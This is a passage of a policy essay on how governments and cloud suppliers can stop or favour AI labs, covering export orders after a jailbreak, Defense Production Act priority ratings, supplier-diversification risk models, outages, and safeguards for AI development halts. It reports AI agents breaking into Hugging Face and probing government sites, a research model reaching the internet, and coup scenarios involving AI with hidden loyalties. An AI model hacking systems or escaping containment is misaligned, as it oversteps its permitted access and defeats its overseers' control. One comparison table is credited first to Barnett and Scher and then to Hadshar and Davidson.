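Michael later said, in the government's defense, that Anthropic had refused to pull back a model after the government learned of the jailbreak, and that the company was under export controls within two hours. Officials who believe a model can help attackers have good reason to act quickly, since each extra day gives more people a chance to misuse it. But Anthropic complained that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The technical findings remain unpublished, and it is unclear whether anyone outside Amazon and the government confirmed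 them before the order.

The legal objection is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. Rasser cites a *Harvard Law Review* analysis pointing out that when a foreigner sends a question to a model on an American server, only the answer leaves the United States, while the software stays. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, filed the first lawsuit, arguing that the order exceeded any authority the government could claim. Fable 5 became available again a week later, which removed much of the urgency, so the legality of such orders remains unsettled.

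Amazon's role in this is unusual because it was Anthropic's supplier, investor, reseller and competitor at once. There is no public evidence that Amazon wanted to hurt Anthropic, and the shutdown must have cost Amazon some sales. If Amazon's researchers found a serious danger, telling the government was the responsible thing to do.

Amazon helped bring about a shutdown without using any of its powers as a supplier. It didn't suspend an account, and its researchers could have found the jailbreak as ordinary users. Unlike other users, though, Amazon had a chief executive who could get the Treasury secretary's attention within a day. Amazon played this role even though it owns part of Anthropic, which should make it reluctant to harm the company.

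Rasser argues that the main failure was the lack of a trusted process for checking such a claim and choosing a proportionate remedy. The review agency Rasser proposes would hear claims about any lab, including Amazon's own.

### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act gives the U.S. government its most direct power over who gets scarce compute. Title I lets the President require companies to accept contracts needed for national defense and perform them before other work. The Commerce Department runs this priority system for most industrial goods and services, and a government order under it is called a *rated order*.

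Suppose the Pentagon needs 20,000 AI chips for six months. A cloud company has 100,000 at one site, all rented in equal shares to five labs. The Pentagon sends the company a contract marked with a priority rating, a delivery date and a statement that federal rules apply. An ordinary rating, called DO, puts the contract ahead of all unrated work. A DX rating, reserved for a few programs of the highest national priority, also puts it ahead of DO orders.

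The cloud company has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 for a DX order. It can refuse if the Pentagon won't pay its usual price, but not on the grounds that it has already promised the machines to someone else. If it has no spare capacity, it has to free some for the order.

The rules do not specify which unrated customer should lose capacity. The company could take 4,000 chips from each of the five labs, which would extend a 90-day training run using all of a lab's chips to about 112 days. Or it could take all 20,000 from one lab. A supplier could therefore legally push out a competitor, and the Pentagon might never learn which lab lost its chips.

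If the cloud company orders new machines to fill the contract, it has to pass the rating on to its own suppliers.

| Company | What it has to do | Who may have to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | Provide the 20,000 chips by the date in the contract | The labs that rent from it |
| Server maker | Build the cloud company's racks first | Other cloud companies |
| Nvidia | Ship the chips for those racks first | Other server makers and their customers |
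| TSMC in Taiwan, SK Hynix in South Korea | Nothing, unless their governments or their contracts require it | Nobody, unless they agree to help |

TSMC's factories in Arizona and the American memory maker Micron would have to obey a rated order. But much of the world's advanced packaging and memory comes from outside the United States, so a rated order can move a customer to the front of Nvidia's queue without increasing the number of chips Nvidia receives from abroad. When supply is short, a lab that uses another cloud company may get its chips months late without knowing that a Pentagon contract caused the delay.

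A displaced lab would have trouble recovering its losses. The Act protects companies from liability for damages from complying with a rated order, so the cloud company could use that as a defense if the lab sued. The lab could ask the Commerce Department for relief or challenge the government in court, but judges usually defer to the President on what national defense requires. A company that deliberately disobeys an order faces a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a cloud company, but its executives also face up to a year in prison.

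Title I also gives the government an *allocations* power to reserve part of a company's capacity or cap how much of something a customer may have. This could affect a particular lab much more directly than a rated order. Presidents have seldom used the allocations power since the Korean War. To control general distribution in the civilian market, the President must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption. That finding would have been easier to make during the shortage of May 2026 than in December.

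There is no public case of the government using the Act to take cloud capacity from a leading AI lab. In February, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act on Anthropic's own product, Claude. Mortlock and colleagues say the Act could in theory have let the President compel the use of Claude on the government's terms. The threat fits poorly with the designation that followed, since the government would have been treating Claude as essential to national defense under one law and as a danger to it under another.

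The Defense Production Act was in use in October 2026 and is probably still in force in December, though its main powers are temporary and Congress has let them lapse before. On October 8 the administration announced up to $150 million for oil refineries under Title III, which funds the expansion of production (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reports another use on October 23. Neither announcement concerned priority orders for chips, which fall under Title I. But Titles I and III have usually had the same expiry date, so the use of Title III in October suggests that Title I was also in force.

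### Michael's warning and the Super Intelligence Force

In an October interview with The Information, Michael said the government could use export controls to keep AI companies in line. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he cited past limits on exporting encryption and on foreigners' access to technology, and said the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. He pointed to the June order as proof that the government would act. He also said that Anthropic's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion.

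According to the summary of The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*, Michael was speaking of labs that don't cooperate with the government, a much broader category than labs with a dangerous model. Export controls exist to protect national security and foreign policy, and a lab can refuse an official's request without threatening either. A court might object if the government used export controls simply to punish a refusal, as Lin did with the supply chain designation. But the June order took two models offline within a day, while Anthropic waited five months for Lin's final ruling on the designation.

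Michael is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump announced on October 4 (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)). As of the next day, Trump had not said what powers it would have (The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026)). The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force asked the President's science advisers to study AI risks, including "model control and accountability".

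The task force has no known power of its own to close a data center, redirect chips or order a lab to withdraw a model. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes it as a group that will make recommendations to the President. Its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). None of its four leaders runs the Commerce Department, which issues export orders and reviews new models that labs submit voluntarily.

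But the leaders can use their own offices and their access to Trump. They warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action" when something went wrong. Michael is building a system for labs to report breaches, jailbreaks and other problems. The reports could help the government stop a dangerous model early. An official who has threatened uncooperative labs with export controls would also get a regular account of each lab's failures.

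In November the Justice Department started a separate unit with a very similar name, the Super Intelligence Task Force. Its job is to keep "bad actors" from manipulating the technology, according to Bonk's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

### China's instructions to chip buyers

Chinese officials have controlled labs' access to chips by telling buyers which chips they can use. In September 2025, China's internet regulator reportedly told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip that Nvidia had made for China. That fall, the government reportedly also told data centers with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign ones if construction was less than 30 percent complete. In January 2026, officials reportedly allowed a few large companies to buy Nvidia's more powerful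 H200. The restrictions help Chinese chip makers such as Huawei and reduce the country's exposure to American export orders. But they also mean that either the American or the Chinese government can cut off a Chinese lab's access to Nvidia's chips.

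## How far using several suppliers restores independence

OpenAI and Anthropic have each signed with several suppliers, partly to get enough capacity and partly to depend less on any one of them. This protects a lab only if it can keep operating with its other suppliers when one cuts it off. If it can't, adding suppliers increases the number of companies that can stop it. If its rivals rent from the same suppliers, one supplier's refusal could stop them all.

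### Concentration, overlap and tolerance

Let s(i,j) be the share of lab i's compute that comes from supplier j, so that each lab's shares add up to 1. A lab's *concentration* measures how heavily it relies on a few suppliers:

concentration of lab i = sum over all j of s(i,j)²

A lab with one supplier has a concentration of 1. A lab that divides its work equally among n suppliers has a concentration of 1/n. *Supplier overlap* measures how far two labs rely on the same companies:

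overlap of labs i and k = sum over all j of the smaller of s(i,j) and s(k,j)

Overlap ranges from 0, for labs with no supplier in common, to 1, for labs that use the same suppliers in the same proportions.

Whether a supplier can stop a lab also depends on the lab's *tolerance*, the share of its compute that it can lose and keep working. Supplier j can stop lab i if s(i,j) is larger than lab i's tolerance. The table applies this to two labs, A and B, and two suppliers, X and Y.

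| Arrangement | Concentration of each lab | Overlap | If both labs tolerate a 60% loss | If both tolerate a 40% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A uses only X, B uses only Y | 1 | 0 | X can stop A, and Y can stop B | X can stop A, and Y can stop B |
| Each lab splits its work evenly | 0.5 | 1 | Neither supplier can stop either lab | Either supplier can stop both labs |
| A gets 70% from X and 30% from Y, and B the reverse | 0.58 | 0.6 | X can stop A, and Y can stop B | X can stop A, and Y can stop B |

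Suppose suppliers X and Y each have a 2 percent chance per year of refusing to serve any AI lab, and that they decide independently. If lab A uses only X and lab B uses only Y, each lab has a 2 percent chance of stopping, and the chance of losing both is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 percent. If both labs instead split their supply evenly between X and Y and can keep running after losing 60 percent of it, each lab's risk falls to 0.04 percent and the chance of losing both stays the same. The labs are safer and their funder is no worse off. But if they can tolerate losing only 40 percent, a refusal by either supplier stops both labs. Each lab's risk then nearly doubles from 2 percent to 3.96 percent. The chance of losing both also rises to 3.96 percent, about 100 times what it was when each lab used a single, different supplier.

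A lab that can tolerate losing 40 percent of its supply would be safe from any single company if it used three equal suppliers, since each would provide only 33 percent. A lab that can tolerate losing only 10 percent would need ten equal suppliers.

How much computing capacity a lab can afford to lose depends on what it is trying to keep going. Judging by its spending in early 2026, Anthropic might tolerate losing nearly 80 percent if it only wanted to keep Claude running, but almost none if it wanted to finish its next model on time. Using several suppliers is also harder for small labs, because a training run needs closely connected chips. A lab that splits 1,000 chips between two clouds has two clusters of 500, and neither can do the work of a single cluster of 1,000.

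Banks have a similar problem. Beale, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, point out that a bank lowers its own chance of failing by spreading its investments, but that when many banks spread them in the same way, they become more likely to fail together. *Quantifying the Impact of Leveraging and Diversification on Systemic Risk* (2013) finds that the more a bank has borrowed, the more it must diversify to stay out of danger. A lab that needs every one of its chips is much like a heavily indebted bank, since a small loss is enough to stop it.

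### When suppliers fail together

X and Y might not fail separately. Engineers who design safety systems often use the beta-factor model to allow for this. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat call it the de facto standard, because the safety standard IEC 61508 considers it. The model divides each unit's chance of failure, q, into a shared part, βq, and a separate part, (1 − β)q. It assumes that when the shared cause occurs, every unit in the group fails, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains. For n labs, the chance that all of them stop is therefore

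βq + (1 − βq) × [(1 − β)q]ⁿ

The table uses the earlier example of five labs that each have a 10 percent chance of stopping, which here means the chance in a given year. The numbers are illustrative.

| Share of the risk that is common to all five labs (β) | Chance that all five stop in the same year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 990 |
| 5% | About 1 in 200 |
| 20% | About 1 in 50 |

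With β at 20 percent, the shared cause has a 2 percent chance of occurring and accounts for nearly all of the 1-in-50 risk of losing every lab. Funding ten labs instead of five would not noticeably reduce that risk. If each of the five labs halved its separate risk from 8 percent to 4 percent, its total risk would fall to about 6 percent, but the chance of losing all five would still be 1 in 50. A funder that wants at least one lab to survive would do better to spend its money on reducing the shared risk.

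The model is crude. A real event might stop three labs out of five, or halve the speed of all of them. Leading labs stop too rarely for anyone to estimate β from experience. The model also treats the shared cause as an accident, whereas a supplier or a government is more likely to act against labs that have annoyed it.

### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

On June 12, 2025, a faulty update at Google Cloud disrupted two competing AI developers at once. Two weeks earlier, Google had added a feature to the system that checks customers' usage limits. The new code lacked proper error handling, according to Google's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025). Google had released the code one region at a time, but the faulty part never ran during the rollout because only a certain kind of policy change could trigger it. Someone made such a change on June 12, and the gradual rollout gave no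 protection because Google manages usage limits globally.

The outage lasted about seven and a half hours, going by the times in CRN's *Google Cloud, Cloudflare Apologize For Massive Outage*. Google's Gemini was down intermittently, and SiliconANGLE (2025) listed Anthropic and Character Technologies, the maker of the chatbot service Character.AI, among the other companies affected. Getting much of its compute from Amazon that year did not fully protect Anthropic.

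Some companies depended on Google without renting anything from it. Cloudflare protects and delivers other companies' websites, and several of its services failed for 2 hours and 28 minutes that day. Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a storage system that ran partly on another company's cloud, and accepted that it was "ultimately responsible for our chosen dependencies". A lab that rented its chips from Amazon and used Cloudflare for its website would have had an overlap of 0 with a Google customer, but the same fault could still have taken its website down.

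The overlap measure also leaves out everything labs buy besides compute. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the customers affected by a Microsoft outage in November that lasted more than 24 hours. The outage disrupted Outlook, Teams and dozens of other services, so the two labs may have mainly lost access to email and meetings.

It can be hard to tell whether a failure was shared. On September 3, 2026, Grok, Claude and ChatGPT all had trouble on the same morning. SpaceXAI reported an outage at its Memphis computing center and apologized to its "impacted compute partners", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic rents machines in Memphis, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* puts the start of Claude's errors within seven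 minutes of Grok's. Anthropic mentioned only an "infrastructure issue" and named no provider. OpenAI's trouble began more than an hour later, and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that the company blamed a routing error. The timing suggests that Memphis may explain Claude's errors and that ChatGPT's were a coincidence. But nobody confirmed either point in the days after the outage, so anyone estimating β would not know how to count these failures.

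### Several clouds and several kinds of chip

Using several clouds protects a lab best when one provider closes the lab's account or has a technical fault. The lab still depends on whatever those providers share, including Nvidia, TSMC and sometimes the same neocloud's data centers. Minimum spending commitments may also make it harder to leave a provider. If Anthropic fell out with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, it might have to keep paying for machines it no longer wanted.

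Every new supplier also has its own interests and conditions. The lease of Colossus in Memphis gave Anthropic another supplier, but also a new worry that Musk might take the machines back. Whether the lease made Anthropic's computing supply more secure depended on how much work Anthropic moved there and how quickly it could have moved that work back.

Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, and CIO Dive reports that it credits this mix with "greater resilience". The claim is reasonable, because a lab that can use only Nvidia's chips has to accept whatever place in the queue Nvidia gives it and can't take up an offer of spare TPUs. But TSMC makes the processors for all three kinds of chip, so Converge Digest's *What We Know About Anthropic’s Infrastructure Commitments So Far* is wrong to conclude that Anthropic no longer depends on "any single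 supply-chain or interconnect bottleneck".

A lab's chip supply also partly depends on which clouds it uses. Only Amazon offers Trainium on a large scale, so a lab that lost Amazon would lose that kind of chip too. If the lab used each kind of chip for different work, the loss could be more disruptive than Amazon's share of its computing suggests. Converge Digest describes Anthropic as using Trainium for its large basic training runs and TPUs mostly for serving customers. If that is right, losing Amazon would disrupt work on Anthropic's next model more than service to Claude's current users. Anthropic could move the training to TPUs, but that would leave fewer for serving customers.

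The balance among suppliers can also shift quickly. Amazon was Anthropic's primary cloud provider in April 2026, but Anthropic is due to get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity through Broadcom starting in 2027, according to a filing quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. That is two and a half times the reported capacity of all Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. Unless its supply from other companies grows as fast, Anthropic could become as dependent on Google's chip designs as it was on Amazon.

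### Owned data centers and custom chips

A lab that owns its data center has no cloud provider that can cut off its access or see its billing records. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, xAI was the only major stand-alone AI developer that owned most of the compute it used, and it has since become part of SpaceX. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly been interested in owning some of the compute they use.

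The main obstacle is cost. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates that the Memphis site cost $12.9 billion for the equivalent of 276,000 H100s, or about $47,000 each. At that price, the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 would have cost about $56 billion. Anthropic has enough cash for that, but it would have to keep buying compute to stay at the frontier. A lab with the equivalent of 1,000 H100s would need about $47 million, more than three of the Department of Energy's larger Genesis awards combined.

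A lab that owns its data center still needs electricity, spare parts and new chips. In October 2026 a fault in an underground cable cut the main power supply to one of Google's London data centers. Haranas reports that a control system there was wrongly configured, and customers had problems for about six hours. Google owned the site and had two others in the region. A lab that put all its money into one building would no longer depend on a landlord, but it would be much more vulnerable to a fire or a power cut. If it borrowed the money, its lenders might also have a claim on the chips.

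The custom chips OpenAI has ordered from Broadcom should reduce its dependence on Nvidia, which can't withhold them or demand a customer list in return for them. But OpenAI will still depend on Broadcom, TSMC and the memory makers. Custom chips may also be harder to replace in an emergency. If a shipment of Nvidia chips fails to arrive, a lab can look for others to rent, but nobody else is likely to have a stock of chips designed for OpenAI.

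### Reserve capacity and longer notice

A lab can better tolerate losing a supplier if it keeps more compute than it needs. If it divides its capacity equally among n suppliers and wants to be able to lose any one of them without slowing down, it needs extra capacity equal to 1/(n − 1) of what it uses. The table shows what this would cost a lab the size of Anthropic in early 2026, which spent about $2 billion a month on compute, and a small lab that rents 1,000 chips at $5 an hour.

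| Equal suppliers | Extra capacity | Extra cost for the large lab, per year | Extra cost for the small lab, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | $24 billion | $44 million |
| 3 | 50% | $12 billion | $22 million |
| 5 | 25% | $6 billion | $11 million |

A lab can use the extra machines for research that it is willing to interrupt. That research is delayed when the lab has to use the machines as a reserve.

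A right to start new machines in an emergency is cheaper, but Amazon's outage of October 19 and 20, 2025 shows why it is less reliable. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that the outage began in DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services in northern Virginia need. For safety, Amazon ran three independent copies of the program that updates the database's network addresses. One copy was running slowly and installed an out-of-date address list. Another copy, which was clearing away old lists, then deleted it. This left the database with no addresses, and none of the copies could restore them.

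Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but customers had trouble starting new machines for about 14 hours. Machines already running stayed up, so a lab with a reserve running on Amazon's cloud could have kept using it, as long as its software didn't need one of the broken services. But a lab that had only planned to start more machines in that region might have received an "insufficient capacity" error, even though the machines existed.

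Five labs could share a reserve to save money. If each uses 1,000 chips, a common reserve of another 1,000 would cost $44 million a year and could replace everything any one of them lost. Giving each lab its own reserve of 1,000 chips would cost $219 million a year in total. But the common reserve would be far too small if one event stopped all five labs, and whoever ran it would decide which lab to rescue.

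A longer notice period gives a lab more time to move to another supplier, and it costs nothing if the supplier never leaves. The supplier will probably want the same notice from the lab in return. If Anthropic and SpaceX replaced their 90 days' notice with a year's, each would gain about nine months of security, but Anthropic would have to pay for about nine more months if it decided to leave, or $28 billion at $3.1 billion a month. For a small lab, 90 days may be long enough to copy its files and find 1,000 chips, but it may not be long enough to finish a training run that has just started. Because contracts usually make exceptions for emergencies and legal orders, a longer notice period protects a lab best from a supplier that has simply changed its plans.

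### Suppliers abroad and separate funders

A data center in another country protects a lab from power cuts at home and partly from its own government, though that depends largely on who owns the data center. Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain belong to an American company that has to obey American orders. They are also exposed to dangers in the region. In March 2026, drone strikes damaged several of them at the start of the war with Iran, and more drone activity disrupted them weeks later. Haranas reports that customers had to move their work to other Amazon sites.

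A foreign supplier is a better safeguard, but it probably uses American chips, as LUMI-AI in Finland will, so the United States could refuse to license further chip exports to it. The host country's government could also close the supplier's data center or demand its records.

Separate funders reduce the risk to a lab's budget. The measures above also apply to funding if s(i,j) is the share of lab i's budget that comes from funder j. Suppose a lab gets 60 percent of its money from the Department of Energy and 40 percent from a private foundation. If it can run on 40 percent of its budget, it can lose either funder and keep operating. Separate funders also make it harder for one official to compare every lab's reports. However, they require a second set of applications and reviews, and both may pay for some of the same research by mistake.

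A second funder, such as a foundation, does little to protect a lab in an emergency if its support comes as time on the same government computer the lab already uses. Five labs with five different funders would all still stop if they all used Oak Ridge and it shut down. Two federal agencies are also not really separate funders when the threat comes from the White House.

### One government over every supplier

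The analysis so far assumes that each supplier makes its own decisions. When a government can give orders to several suppliers, they count as one supplier with their combined share. If lab A gets half its compute from X and half from Y, and both must obey the same government, that share is 100 percent. The lab's concentration is back to 1, and its overlap with every other lab in that position is also 1. No lab has a high enough tolerance to survive losing that share.

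The companies that supply the leading American labs are nearly all American. If the US government had the legal power to order a halt, or could frighten suppliers into going further than the law required, it could get around most of these remedies.

| Remedy | How the US government could still reach the lab |
|---|---|
| Several clouds | It could give Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave the same order |
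| Several kinds of chip | Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are all American |
| An owned data center | It could order the lab itself to stop |
| Custom chips | Broadcom is American, and the chips run in data centers the government can reach |
| Reserve capacity | The order would cover the reserve too, if an American company held it |
| Longer notice | A supplier under a legal order might not have to give any |
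| A foreign supplier | It could refuse export licenses for the supplier's next chips |
| Separate funders | Money can't buy compute that nobody may sell to the lab |

A foreign supplier offers the most protection against such an order, because its machines would keep running at first. Suppose a lab gets half its compute from a European company, keeps copies of its models there, and can operate after losing up to 60 percent of its compute. If an order cut off its American suppliers, the lab could keep working with the remaining half, but it would soon fall behind without new chips.

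Even this assumes that the lab is allowed to keep using the European machines. An American lab has to obey American law wherever it rents its computers. The government can also order the lab directly, as it did with Anthropic in June, without involving the cloud companies. A lab in that position has to rely on the courts and Congress.

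## Using shared control for safety without handing it to one faction

A lab that owns some of its chips, rents others in Europe and keeps machines in reserve is harder for a hostile official to stop, but it is also harder to stop if its next model turns out to be dangerous. Some researchers therefore want governments to strengthen common points of control rather than remove them.

### Why a halt has to reach every lab

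OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work in 2026, but they acted separately, and their decisions did not bind any other lab. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model found a way to reach the internet. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported the Anthropic pause on September 2.

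A lab loses little by pausing for eleven days. If it paused alone for six months, its rivals would release better models, and one of them might develop the dangerous capability anyway. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with other labs, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that those labs might not agree.

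Such an agreement might also be illegal. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors, might prevent a coordinated pause. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said in April that the division discussed collaboration among AI companies "every single day" (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). By late September, Altman's support for Anthropic's call to slow down had helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

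A government order to every lab would avoid most of this problem, because the labs would be obeying the law rather than making a deal. But President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

If a government wanted a halt, shared suppliers would make it easier to enforce. When five labs rent from the same three cloud companies, the government needs only those three to cooperate, and a lab that wanted to continue in secret would have to get chips somewhere else.

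### What a halt would take

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue for building the means to halt AI development before anyone decides to use them. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe unless governments change course. They call the technology, laws and institutions needed for a halt an *Off Switch*. A *Halt* is a worldwide stop to frontier AI work until researchers are justifiably confident that it can resume safely. They think reaching that confidence could take decades.

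They compare this plan with three other possible futures. The ratings below are their own judgments. *Lock-in* here means that harmful conditions become permanent, for instance under a stable worldwide dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch, then a Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
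| Light regulation, much like today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Even in the scenario they favor, Hadshar and Davidson rate the risk of lock-in no lower than under light regulation. The plan therefore offers a great deal to people who mainly fear losing control of AI, but little to people who mainly fear a dictatorship. Much of the disagreement over shared control is about how likely each danger is, and Hadshar and Davidson rate the danger from misaligned AI lower than many others do.

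*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures that a halt might use. It rates 15 as facing no technical obstacle, 12 as needing significant work and 8 as lacking a working prototype. The measures that are ready include tracking chip shipments with the manufacturers' help, inspecting data centers and switching off chips there. Chips that report their own location or enforce limits on their own use are not ready. For now, a halt would therefore depend on people at suppliers and data centers, who could enforce it unevenly.

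Even if every supplier cooperated, unmonitored compute and better algorithms could defeat a halt. Most AI compute is probably outside the five leading labs, so an order that covered only them would leave many chips running. Better algorithms let a lab do the same work with fewer chips. If they halved the compute required every year, which is only an assumption, a 90-day training run that now takes 38,000 H100s would take about 1,200 after five years, slightly more than the Korean ministry offered a single team.

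Barnett and colleagues would therefore also ban some research on algorithms. Their proposed measures include tracking important researchers and monitoring those researchers' computers. They hope to exempt consumer computers, unless dangerous work comes to need very little compute. A halt that started with a few cloud companies could thus end up intruding on many people.

They also describe a simpler plan, a worldwide stop to the production of new AI chips. Chip factories are so large, expensive and fragile that rival countries could easily check that production had stopped. Nobody would have to judge individual labs, but each lab would be left with the compute it already had. A stop at the end of 2025 would have frozen OpenAI's compute at nearly three times SpaceXAI's.

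Stopping a model that is already running is a different problem, because a model needs far fewer chips to run than to train and may be running at small sites that nobody monitors. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power to such a system quickly. In two recent cases, data centers that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. The paper lists six responses in order of severity, from monitoring the system to disconnecting the site from the grid. The developer, the company using the model, the cloud provider or the data center's operator controls the first four. If these companies won't act, officials would realistically have to go to court. Colgan and colleagues find that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect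 how to stop it.

### When four labs stop and the fifth continues

Anyone who can halt every lab could also exempt one. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why this could be dangerous. Seizing a country has always required help from many soldiers and officials, and enough of them could refuse. Advanced AI might do much of that work instead. Leaders could fill an army or a bureaucracy with AI systems that obey only them, or a few insiders could secretly train systems to serve their own interests. A small group might also gain exclusive access to AI that is very good at hacking, designing weapons or planning strategy. Exclusive access becomes more likely if one project gets far ahead. A selective halt would give one project such a lead, and AI that speeds up AI research could turn a small lead into a large one.

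In a hypothetical case, five labs each rent 200,000 chips from the same cloud companies, and each is about to start a 90-day training run for a new model. Then Lab A finds that its latest model can break into the control systems of power plants. The government orders a 90-day halt to all training, but exempts Lab E so that it can find and repair weaknesses in the grid. Somebody needs to do that work, and Lab E may be the best choice.

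Labs A to D stop, leaving 800,000 chips idle. Lab E says that the repairs are urgent and asks for the idle chips too. Nobody outside the government and Lab E can see how it uses them. The table shows how much training Lab E could complete if it used all the chips to train new models, assuming that five times the chips do five times the work.

| Days since the order | Labs A to D | Lab E with its own chips | Lab E with all the chips |
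|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | None | One-fifth of a run | 1 run |
| 30 | None | One-third of a run | 1.7 runs |
| 90 | None | 1 run | 5 runs |

No lab would do quite this well, because clusters become less efficient as they grow and researchers need time to plan each new model. But when the halt ends, Labs A to D still have to train the model that Lab E could have finished on day 18. They are also best able to notice that Lab E's models had a hidden loyalty, but they have spent three months without a comparable model of their own to study.

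This halt also fails as a safety measure, because dangerous research continues at Lab E on five times as many chips and with no competitor to point out mistakes. People who fear rogue AI and people who fear a coup therefore have the same reason to object to the exemption. The government could have limited the exemption to named repairs using Lab A's existing model, barred Lab E from training anything new and left the other chips idle. It could also have let engineers from a halted lab inspect the work.

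An order to halt training can favor one lab without exempting it. For example, the halt might cover every training run above 10²⁶ operations when Lab E's next run needs 9 × 10²⁵. Or it might start in April when a funder knows from its monthly reports that Lab E will finish training in March. Both orders treat all five labs alike on paper, and both could be issued in good faith.

### Rules for whoever gives the order

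The table compares several ways to limit this power. The answers are typical ones, and a law could change most of them.

| Design | Who decides | How fast | Who can refuse | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by several bodies | For example, two out of three | Hours or days | Any two of the three | Whoever the law allows |
| Published criteria and court review | An agency, then a judge | Days for the agency, weeks or months for the court | The judge | A lab that has to stop |
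| Orders that expire | The agency, again at each renewal | At once | Whoever has to approve the renewal | A lab that has to stop, though the order may end first |
| Equal treatment | The legislature, when it defines which labs an order covers | No added delay | A supplier told to stop only some of those labs | A lab that has to stop while another continues |
| Independent allocator | A board that the funder can't dismiss | Days or weeks | The board | A lab that loses its chips |
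| Neutrality duties on clouds | A regulator or court, after a complaint | Months | A cloud company asked to favor one lab | Any customer |
| Halts by the labs themselves | Each lab | Seconds | The lab | Nobody outside it |

Requiring approval from several bodies can make an abusive halt less likely without making a justified one harder. Suppose each of three bodies, judging separately, would approve 90 percent of justified halts and 20 percent of abusive ones. The last column adds a 10 percent chance that one person controls all three and wants the abusive halt.

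| Approval needed | Justified halts approved | Abusive halts approved | Abusive halts approved if one person may control all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body | 90% | 20% | 28% |
| Two of three | 97% | 10% | 19% |
| All three | 73% | 0.8% | 11% |

Requiring approval from two of the three bodies is better in every column than relying on one. Requiring all three stops nearly all the abusive orders but also blocks more than a quarter of the justified ones. If one person might control all three bodies, that possibility accounts for nearly all the abuse that remains when all three must approve. This is a common-cause failure, so adding a fourth body that answers to the same person would hardly help. Three agencies whose heads the President can dismiss would offer much less protection than one agency, a court and a committee of Congress.

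*Published criteria* give a judge a standard for reviewing an order. Under an executive order of June 2026, the US government may test a new model for up to 30 days before release if the developer agrees. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* argues that the rules don't settle when the 30 days begin, what justifies an extension or what happens when they run out. It also proposes that the developer be free to release the model at the deadline unless the government names a legal power to restrict it, and that every review end in one of a few listed outcomes, with written reasons. If the same rules applied to a halt, an order that exempted Lab E would have to include the reasons for the exemption.

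Courts may still be too slow. Anthropic waited five months for a final ruling on one of its supply chain designations, and Lab E needed only 18 days for its first new model. A judge can suspend an order much sooner, but may hesitate when the government says lives are at risk.

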